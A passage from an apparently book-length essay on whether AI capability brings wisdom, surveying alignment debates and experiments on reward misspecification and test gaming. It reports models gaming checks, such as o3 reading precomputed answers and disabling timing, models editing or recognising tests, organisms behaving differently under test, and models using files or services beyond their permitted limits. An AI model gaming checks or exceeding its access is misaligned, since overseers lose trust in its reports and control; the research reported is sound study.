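Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, replied to both Kruel and Loosemore in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand what people wanted, perhaps better than they did, because it would be good at prediction. But whether it would use this knowledge to give people what they wanted, he argued, would depend on how people had built it.

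Bensinger argued that before we can tell a machine to "do what we mean" and leave the details to its intelligence, someone has to build a machine on which this instruction has the intended effect. At that stage, the machine is not yet intelligent enough to explain how to do it. Later it may be able to explain this perfectly, but by then its existing objective will determine what it does with the explanation.

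Another participant in the debate gave a simpler example. A program uses Newton's laws to predict the path of a tennis ball so that a mechanical arm can hit it back. When the programmers switch it on, the arm moves the racket out of the ball's way every time. The physics is correct, but someone has inserted a wrong instruction about how to use the prediction, so better physics would only make the arm better at avoiding the ball.

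Anyone watching would notice that fault and correct it within minutes. Bensinger was worried about faults that are harder to see. He pointed out that when a machine has a false picture of the world, its plans fail, whatever it is trying to achieve, and those failures give it the feedback it needs to correct the picture. A machine with a slightly wrong objective gets no such feedback, because it is succeeding by its own measure, so people have to notice the error and correct it.

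Tests before release may not reveal whether a system has the objective its developers intended. Suppose a company trains a system to run a warehouse and wants goods to reach customers. Training could have produced a system with that objective, or one that aims to have as many deliveries as possible recorded in the company's database. During testing the system cannot edit the database, so it can only get a delivery recorded by making it. A system that plans bad routes scores poorly with either objective, and the company rejects it or trains it further. A system that plans well passes, even if its objective is to maximize recorded deliveries.

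The rule for updating probabilities shows how little the company has learned about the objective:

odds of A over B after a pass = odds before × P(pass | A) / P(pass | B)

If both systems pass 99% of the tests, the fraction equals 1, so even a thousand passes don't change the odds. The company has strong evidence that the system is capable but none about which objective it has. The difference between the objectives starts to matter when the system gains access to the database or becomes capable enough to find a way in.

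The remedy is to test the system in situations where objectives A and B would lead to different actions. If each test has a 10% chance of exposing B, the chance that 50 tests all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, the same half of one per cent as before, so by Kruel's arithmetic the tests would probably expose B. This again assumes that the tests are independent. It also assumes that the testers have thought of B, or at least of situations unusual enough to expose it, and that the system behaves in tests as it would in real use.

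A system may also have a clean record because it is weak. In 2019 OpenAI worried about the dangers of releasing its language model GPT-2. Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, recalls representing Google in a discussion of the release and wanting to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed no one, so he was right, but he now thinks it was for the wrong reasons. The model was too weak to cause harm, so its record was no guide to what more capable models might do.

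Bensinger's argument shows that understanding is not enough, which is a version of insufficiency. It does not show that developers will fail to supply what is missing. To support that further claim, he argued that far more people were working on making AI capable than on making it safe, and that developers would probably want intelligence first because it is useful for almost any goal. These claims are about priorities in 2013, which can change.

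### Are goals and capabilities developed together?

Bensinger pictured making a machine intelligent and giving it the right goals as two separate jobs. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the classic arguments for AI risk, doubts that they are separate in practice. He rejects what he calls the *process orthogonality thesis*, which holds that the process of giving a system capabilities is independent of the process of giving it goals. The ordinary orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, so one can accept it and still agree with Garfinkel about how people build AI systems.

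Garfinkel uses "goal" loosely, to mean anything it is sometimes useful to think of a system as trying to do. Developers build a system through a long series of changes to lines of code or to the weights of a network. If process orthogonality were true, they could sort these changes into those that affect what the system can do and those that affect what it tries to do. Garfinkel says that many changes affect both. His examples include the chess computer Deep Blue and OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play a complicated video game by reinforcement learning. Each update that made OpenAI Five better at the game also made it more sensible to describe the program as trying to win.

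He grants that the two can be separated to some degree. Adding a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code would probably produce a program that tries to lose. He expects it would be worse at losing than the original was at winning, but still fairly capable. The sluice-gate machine, whose goal can be reversed with no loss of capability, is therefore an extreme case.

In the classic picture, AI becomes steadily more capable, and a separate group of researchers faces a deadline to work out what goals to give it before it becomes dangerous. That picture changes if goals and capabilities take shape together. A company that wants a robot to clean houses has to shape what the robot tends to do, or it has no product. A robot that threw away the furniture to reduce dust would be a bad cleaner, and the company would find out early. Garfinkel mostly disagrees with the idea of the deadline.

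One critic answered that most of the progress behind Deep Blue was in general computing, which would have served any purpose equally well. The critic also argued that as the program improved, its only final goal, to win at chess, stayed the same, while its instrumental goals, the things it pursued as a means to winning, changed. Garfinkel replied that the line between final and instrumental goals is usually blurred, and that he does not think there is a definite answer to which of his cat's goals are final. He seems right about cats, but the distinction is easier to draw for a program trained on a single score.

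Another critic thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, looked more like the classic picture, because pre-training supplied its knowledge and developers could decide afterwards how the model should use it. Current practice seems to be a mixture. When developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests, the same updates can both improve its programming and change what it tends to aim at.

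The same critic pointed out that Garfinkel's view could be bad for safety. If developers could give a system any goal at any level of capability, they would only need to work out which goal they wanted. But if goals and capability develop together, developers might know which goal they want and still have no affordable way to train a highly capable system to have it.

It is also unclear whether the goals that come with capability are the dangerous kind. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* calls "goal-directedness" a vague idea. In the standard argument, most goals are dangerous because a system pursues them with a zealous drive to control everything. Businesses will pay for systems that carry tasks through to the end, but this may be a different property, and a company could train for it without producing that drive.

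Garfinkel's view strengthens the optimist's case when a bad goal makes a bad product. It does not apply to the warehouse system, because both objectives make an equally good product until the system can access the database.

### What language models changed

People on both sides of the 2013 debate had to imagine a machine that understood ordinary speech. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an influential parable of the time, describes one that doesn't. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have an Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting events until it gets the result you asked for. You can't instruct it in English, so you show it a photograph of her and ask it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The building explodes and throws her body far from the centre. You could keep adding conditions forever and still leave something out, because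 the wish to save her depends on nearly everything you value.

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models should have changed people's minds about how hard it is to give a machine a usable account of what people value. Many writers had expected it to be very hard. GPT-4, the leading model of the day, could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person could. Given a description of the exploding building, it would answer that this was not what the person wanted. Developers had not had to write down all the conditions, because the model had learned them from human writing.

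Yudkowsky and his allies answered that they had never doubted a clever machine could understand human values. They said the parable was about how much information a wish contains, and that the hard part was always making the machine act on what it understood. Barnett replied that he knew this distinction and that his claim was about behaviour. He said the models of the time did what people asked, let people shut them down and did not pursue long-term aims of their own unless somebody trained them to.

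One of Kruel's opponents then switched to a different argument. He said that he and others had always expected machines to follow instructions while they were too weak to seize power, and he quoted a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that describes Kruel's trend almost exactly. In Bostrom's story, driverless vehicles and military robots cause some accidents at first, but fewer as their software improves. The public concludes from good data that smarter AI is safer, so researchers go ahead with a far more intelligent system, which turns on them.

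Barnett objected that this reply would work only if the models were pretending to be helpful while they waited for their chance, and he saw no sign of that. His opponent answered that no pretence is necessary. Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by pleasing him in ordinary ways, but then it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. As with the warehouse system, the early good behaviour involved no pretence, but the objective was never quite the intended one.

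This reply is coherent, but if both theories predict good behaviour by weak systems, then that behaviour is little evidence against the pessimists and no evidence for them. Barnett asked only for a moderate change of view, and by the end his opponent had conceded much of it. He agreed that it was lucky that general knowledge had arrived before the ability to pursue goals over long periods, because researchers then had time to study models that understood a great deal but could do rather little. He still put the chance of disaster above 50%, partly because he now expected advanced AI sooner.

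Bensinger's point about timing is also weaker because models gained understanding before they became powerful. He said that nobody can ask a superintelligence how to build the machine that will become it, but developers can ask a moderately capable model that is not yet dangerous. Anthropic did something like this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises its own answers using written principles and developers then train it on the improved versions. The model's understanding of ethical language thus helps to shape what it tends to do. The method does not guarantee that the model learns the intended objective, but the understanding can come early enough to be useful.

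Barnett predicted that over the next few years models would become much better at acting on their own and would remain about as easy to correct. People have since started to give AI agents real tasks, and Schneier (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, applies the old problem of wishes to these agents. Every request leaves most of its conditions unstated. A competent person fills the gaps from the situation and shared culture, or asks. Even so, a friend may bring you hot coffee when you wanted iced, and people misunderstand each other more often when they have less in common. An agent can go much further wrong. Schneier imagines one that buys a coffee plantation when asked for coffee. Language models made the Outcome Pump's kind of ignorance rare, but an agent must also judge, each time, whether it knows enough to act.

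### Engineering analogies now

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the pessimistic case from engineering in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare advanced AI to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers cannot physically repair a probe once it has left Earth. A reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and the margin between useful power and disaster is narrow. In computer security, an intelligent attacker searches for cases the designers missed. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would combine these difficulties, and that its makers would understand it far less well than engineers understand reactors.

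Yudkowsky and Soares start from the reason software became more dependable, which is that people could learn from each failure and try again. They expect no second chance after an AI has taken control, so the method that made flying safe would be unavailable when people needed it most. Tests on weaker systems would help only if their results still held for a system strong enough to take control.

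Critics of the book have focused on this gap between the weaker systems and the strong one. If capability rises in small steps, each generation is only a little stronger than the one people have just studied, and some failures should be serious enough to learn from but small enough to survive. The one-shot argument is much more persuasive if progress comes in a sudden leap. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, complained that it did too little to defend that assumption. Its defenders reply that even a gradual path contains a first moment at which an AI could succeed in taking over. This is true, but how dangerous that moment is depends on how much it differs from the moments before, so the argument returns to the question that divided Kruel from his opponents.

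The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from the history of technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a powerful general technology, like electricity, that will spread through society over decades as organisations learn to use it. They think a system would have to work well in minor jobs long before anybody gave it control of something important. A system that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail at those jobs, so nobody would give it more important ones.

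This is a strong answer to the dopamine drip and the coffee plantation, but a weaker one to the warehouse system, which does every minor job well. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose safeguards that do not require anyone to know the system's objective. They want organisations to limit what each system may do, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other machinery. The beam cut-off that AECL eventually added to the Therac-25 shows how well this can work. But AECL had earlier left out such protections, and Knight Capital traded without an automatic limit. Organisations often remove or neglect safeguards when the burden seems to outweigh the benefit. A safeguard would also face a harder test from an AI system able to look for ways round it than from a router.

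Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, thinks pessimists set too high a standard for the accuracy of an AI's motivations, at least for the immediate problem. They often reason that human values are intricate, that training will capture them imperfectly and that a superintelligence would magnify the error until nothing of value was left. That standard suits an AI that is going to reshape the whole world according to its own objective, which would need to be almost exactly right. But he thinks an AI that follows instructions and reliably rejects opportunities to deceive people or seize power could be safe to work with even if its other motivations were quite strange.

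Carlsmith's proposal would give developers a margin for error by letting them over-engineer an AI's motives, much as Hoare's programmers over-engineered their code. He accepts that it leaves a hard problem. An AI must reject its first real opportunity to seize power, and developers cannot safely offer it real opportunities for practice. They have to rely on its behaviour carrying over from situations that are safe to test to those that are not. That requires a good understanding of how training generalises, which is less demanding than giving the AI a perfect copy of human values.

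The economist Robin Hanson puts more trust in ordinary testing. He expects the owners of AI systems to test them in many conditions, watch them in use and change them when they go wrong, as makers of other complicated products do. Owners have money and reputations to lose, and Hanson finds it hard to believe that a system's aims could drift far from what its owners wanted without any of them noticing.

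Two security faults complicate this argument. Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, a program that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. One computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. If the sender overstated the length, the other computer filled the rest of the reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. The fault was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Log4Shell, a fault in a widely used logging program, lasted about eight years, until 2021. Logging a message that contained a certain kind of web address could make the program fetch code from that address and run it. The program's developers had deliberately added the feature that allowed this, so in Boehm's terms it was largely a failure of validation.

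The owners of the affected systems had plenty to lose and ran the software constantly. But normal use had almost no chance of exposing Heartbleed, because correctly written programs send the right message length. In the warehouse formula, the sound program and the faulty one passed every ordinary test equally often, so years of success did not help tell them apart. Hanson can fairly answer that people repaired both faults once they knew about them and that the internet survived. The repairs were possible because OpenSSL neither hid its fault nor resisted correction.

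## Experiments on programs that pursue a measurable goal

The warehouse system that makes real deliveries only until it can edit the database is imaginary, but researchers can build small versions of it. They give a program a measurable goal that differs slightly from what they want, make the program more capable, and measure how well it achieves each. Computer scientists first discovered by accident that a program can meet its measurable goal without doing what they want.

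### Early programs that fooled their makers

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would discover new rules of thumb and then use them to discover more. It gave every rule a "worth" of up to 1,000, based on how useful the rule had been, and, other things being equal, preferred rules with a higher worth. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet of spaceships for a national tournament of the war game Traveller. The fleet won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played. The organisers changed the game's rules, and a different Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

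In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes H59, one of the first rules that the program Eurisko made for itself. Its worth quickly rose to 999, and at first nobody could see why. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko produced a valuable conjecture. This was hard to prevent, because the rules could rewrite Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against them. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it. Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible, but fortunately it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

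The fleets had won by combining the tournament's rules in unusual ways, and H59 exploited Eurisko's own scoring in a similar way. Lenat was pleased with the fleets' wins and had to repair the problem H59 caused, but nothing in the program represented the difference between the two results.

Similar things happen in digital evolution, where a computer makes random changes to many small programs and keeps those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects dozens of researchers' stories about it. In one, simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to walk fast instead became very tall and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. In another, a program that was supposed to sort lists returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In a third, a researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster.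 He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms then evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs typical of the test, and to copy themselves quickly everywhere else. They passed the test for the same reason as the warehouse system, although they could not plan anything.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that such surprises are common in their field. They are probably right, but they asked people for surprising stories, so their collection cannot show how often the surprises occur.

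In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM), the software engineer David Parnas describes a box that a Carnegie Mellon student built around 1964, which consistently beat people at a guessing game with pennies. It only remembered its opponent's moves and assumed that patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew this could beat it. Parnas was also an examiner of a 1967 thesis about a program that supposedly understood drawings and questions about them. He asked to try the program himself and repeatedly made it fail. The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that it "was not designed for antagonistic users".

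These programs were weak, but they did not game anything. The people watching were misled because they took a good demonstration as a proxy for ability. Parnas also argues that people can use rules of thumb safely because they ignore a rule when it recommends something stupid, while a computer follows it anyway. That was true of H59, but it is less clearly true of a language model, which can often point out that an instruction or a test is wrong.

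### Faulty rewards and stronger networks

Unlike these stories, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) compares weak programs with strong ones. Pan and colleagues trained programs of different capability on the same faulty rewards in four simulations, which covered road traffic, a government's response to Covid, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations, each of which omitted, underweighted or mismeasured part of a "true" reward. The programs trained on the proxy alone, and the researchers then measured both rewards.

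The researchers mostly varied capability by changing the neural network's size by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

One of the sudden falls involved a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose nine cars slow to 25 metres per second to let a tenth join at 20. The average speed is (9 × 25 + 20) / 10 = 24.5. If the tenth car stops and the others carry on at 30, the average is (9 × 30 + 0) / 10 = 27. The proxy improves, but the average journey time gets worse because the tenth car never finishes its journey.

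Other ways of adding capability had similar effects. When the traffic controller could adjust the cars' acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

The count of five depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward, and the traffic cases are more convincing than the insulin and Covid cases. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment, yet many patients would prefer the larger networks' plans. In the Covid simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It did worse only on political cost, which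 the proxy left out.

Greater capability also helped in one Riverraid experiment. The proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. A proxy does no harm if the best way to satisfy it is also a good way to do the job. Even in this experiment, however, some programs found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start, where nothing could hit it.

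Designers can't rely on a poor match with the true reward to recognise a bad proxy in advance, because programs gamed some proxies that were strongly correlated with the true reward. Only one proxy, the average speed of the merging traffic, was negatively correlated with it. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared a program's actions with those of a smaller, trusted program. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

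These experiments come close to testing whether capability is insufficient for wisdom, because they increase capability while keeping the reward fixed. In several cases, more capability plainly made the outcome worse. But Pan and colleagues put the faults in the rewards on purpose, so the results do not show how often developers make such mistakes. The networks also knew nothing beyond their simulation, so someone who thinks judgement comes with general understanding can dismiss this evidence as easily as the evidence from Knight's router.

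### How far a proxy can be pushed

Language models are a better test of that view. When developers train them on people's choices between answers, they often use those choices to build a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well with the reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far one can optimize against such a proxy before the answers get worse. Human judges would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them, and its scores counted as the true scores. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies, which were smaller reward models, on the large model's comparisons of answers.

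The simplest way to push is best-of-*n* selection. The language model writes *n* answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues describe the strength of the selection by *d*, the distance between the chosen answers and those the model would ordinarily write. Technically, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n* it depends only on *n*:

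*d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 3.2. If the starting model's average score counts as zero, the true score follows the curve

true score = *d*(*a* − *b d*)

Here *a* represents the initial benefit of selection, and *b* how quickly the proxy's faults reduce it. Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1. The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, which reaches zero at *d* = 5, where the true score peaks at 2.5. The true score then falls to 1.6 at *d* = 8 and to zero at *d* = 10. At that point the selected answers are no better than the first one the model wrote, and beyond it they are worse. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so anyone who looks only at the proxy will not see the decline.

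These values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, but smaller reward models had a larger *b*, and their true scores began to fall much sooner. The shape of the curve is well supported, because Gao and colleagues chose it from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

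Some of the gap between the two scores is due to luck. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus a random error, and both vary equally. An answer that scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points above average in true quality, because picking high scorers also picks lucky errors. It is still better than average, so this kind of luck cannot make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

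A harmless example comes from OpenAI. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that is pessimistic about advanced AI, one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, which also mentioned creatures excessively.

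Gao and colleagues also tried a language model five times larger, and the result may count against the idea that capability makes gaming worse. The larger model initially wrote better answers and gained less from selection, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same. Making the reward model larger clearly helped, because a more capable reward model was harder to game.

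They tested only two sizes of language model, however, and warn that neither was capable enough to actively manipulate its judge. Their curves might not hold for a model that could. Because they used a stand-in for the human judge, their experiment also doesn't show how real judges can be fooled. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human approval learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

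*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for training methods that use people's choices directly, without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. A more capable model may therefore be less easily misled by a crude feature of its training data, even if it is better at finding subtle faults.

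### Coding models and their tests

Language models can game a proxy more directly in programming tasks, because a model that can edit files can often access the tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes many examples. In one, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the function that let the scoring system time it properly, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast as well as correct.

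o3 did this far more often on some tasks than on others. METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one of them. METR suggests that the difference may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder.

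*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions, so that models could not pass honestly. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the model had gamed the test, whereas with ordinary tests researchers have to inspect a suspiciously good result to find out how the model got it.

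On altered tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing large programs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when a single test was wrong. On shorter tasks from another benchmark, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test, or redefining "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

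How often the models gamed the tests depended heavily on the set-up. On one version of the shorter tasks, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's rate on the SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the apparent poor judgement in the two OpenAI models went away once they had an accepted way to stop.

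### Whether newer models game tests more

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed the tests more, but that newer Claude models did so less than an older one. Results from other experiments are just as mixed.

| Source | Earlier or comparison model | Later or further-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test | o3: 39% | GPT-5: 76% |
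| Zhong and colleagues, same tasks | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 70% | Claude Sonnet 4: 48%; Opus 4.1: 54% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tasks with software tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5: 0% |
| *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), comparing two related models | DeepSeek-V3: 0.6% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero: 13.9% |
| *Reward Hacking*, summarising Anthropic's tests on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |

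The rows come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row mean much. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of such measurements, advises against pooling them into one rate and does not infer any general effect of scale. Its DeepSeek comparison is between two closely related models that differ in their reinforcement learning. The large gap between their results suggests that this training, rather than size, produced the gaming, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

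Results from 2026 are also mixed. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gamed its software tests more than any other publicly tested model and tried to hide it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the gamed runs. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the share of test scenarios in which Anthropic's models used files or credentials from outside their permitted area fell from 39% to 3.1% over three versions. But the newest version more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier ones did, so its behaviour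 outside tests is harder to predict.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models from several developers on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules some of the time, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal. In one test, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

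A model may also have a low cheating rate because it is too weak to find the loophole, or because it is strong enough to do the task honestly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that attempts to cheat were concentrated on the hardest problems, where almost every leading model it tested (GPT models were not included) tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out. As models improve, they could game today's benchmarks less but still cheat on tasks they find hard. The impossible tasks avoid this problem because even a highly skilled model cannot pass them honestly.

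A single test also doesn't show a model's general tendency to game its goal. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text-based games and found that a model's behaviour with one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best combinations of winning often and gaming little, so the two can at least go together. Gaming is also only one trait. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 found it less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but less honest under pressure than recent ones.

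### Bad motives or a bad test

When a model games a test, one response is to blame the test. H59 had no motives in any ordinary sense, and we can explain why it collected credit without supposing that it had any. Zhong and colleagues' loosest prompt told models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed the tests had resolved this contradiction, perhaps badly. AISI likewise uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive.

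But a faulty test does not explain everything, because o3, unlike H59, could describe what its designers intended. After o3 produced the plan for the graphics-chip program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. This looks more like a wrong objective than a misunderstanding, to use the distinction drawn for the agent with the complaints backlog. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably said that its gaming *was* what the user intended. An answer given afterwards also may not describe what caused the behaviour. AISI's models acknowledged their rule-breaking inconsistently and called it wrong less than half the time.

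If a model games a test because it misunderstands the task, clearer instructions should help. They nearly eliminated GPT-5's gaming on the shorter tasks, but METR had much less success with o3 on a different task. According to MIRI, o3 planned to game the test in 16 of 20 runs with the original wording and in 19 of 20 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. That difference hardly shows that the request made things worse, but the request clearly didn't help. When METR presented the task as real scientific research with consequences, o3 still did this in 14 of 20 runs. METR admits that o3 could probably recognize the scenario as contrived.

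Tests where gaming no longer works give better evidence about what a model has learned, because if the model still tries it, a loophole in the current test cannot be the whole explanation. In one METR task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, although the task contained no answers. *Coding or Cheating?* blocked the usual shortcuts, and models then searched the program's history, its hidden storage and the rest of the computer for a solution. The paper interprets this as a habit the models acquired in training environments that leaked answers.

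*Countdown-Code* (2026) produced such a habit deliberately. It trained small models on number puzzles where they could interfere with the program that checked their answers. The same models then gamed ordinary programming tests in a different way, by writing the expected outputs into their solutions. Between 5% and 40% of their solutions that passed the visible tests looked like gaming. The paper also reports that larger models were more vulnerable, but the models it compared had 7 or 8 billion weights and differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

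A bad test in training can therefore leave a model with a bad objective, meaning a tendency that carries over to tasks without the original fault. The model need not be malicious for this to happen. METR considered o3's behaviour fairly harmless at the time, because the model described what it was doing and its programs failed in obvious ways. METR knew of only one case of a person gaming its tasks this way, even though people earned more for better scores. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

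Developers can penalise a model whenever they catch it gaming a task, but METR warns that this also rewards gaming they fail to catch. It cites work by OpenAI in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes still did so in ways that were harder to detect. METR would rather fix the scoring, much as Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code from its rules. Zhong and colleagues tried a similar approach with coding models. Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming to almost nothing, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the ordinary tasks, but they could still write code that recognised each test.

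## Measurements of safety traits across AI models of different capability

A new model may game tests less than older ones but behave worse in other ways. To find out whether more capable models generally behave better, researchers have to score many models on many traits and compare the rankings. Only this kind of evidence can test independence, the claim that capability and wisdom are unrelated in practice.

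### One score for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) suspected that many AI safety tests mostly measure capability. If so, a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

They first needed a single measure of capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school arithmetic, medicine and common sense, and put the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the set of weights that best separated the models. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results:

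capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z*₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that was good at arithmetic was usually good at medical questions too.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, −1 means it is reversed, and 0 means there is no relation. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. In the table, a higher score always means safer behaviour.

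| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what most people consider wrong | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
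| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round safeguards | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The benchmarks at the top of the table mainly test knowledge. A model can score well on ETHICS by recognising that a described action is wrong, regardless of what it would do itself. The sycophancy and adventure-game tests measure what a model does, and the more capable models did worse on them. The last row tests whether a model knows how to make a weapon, which is a capability and doesn't indicate its judgement.

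Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and conduct, but warn against relying on it without measuring. They found that about half of the benchmarks followed capability, and that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which ones would.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of trait. A model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model reports and what turns out to be true. For a model that always reports the same confidence and is right with probability *p*, it comes to

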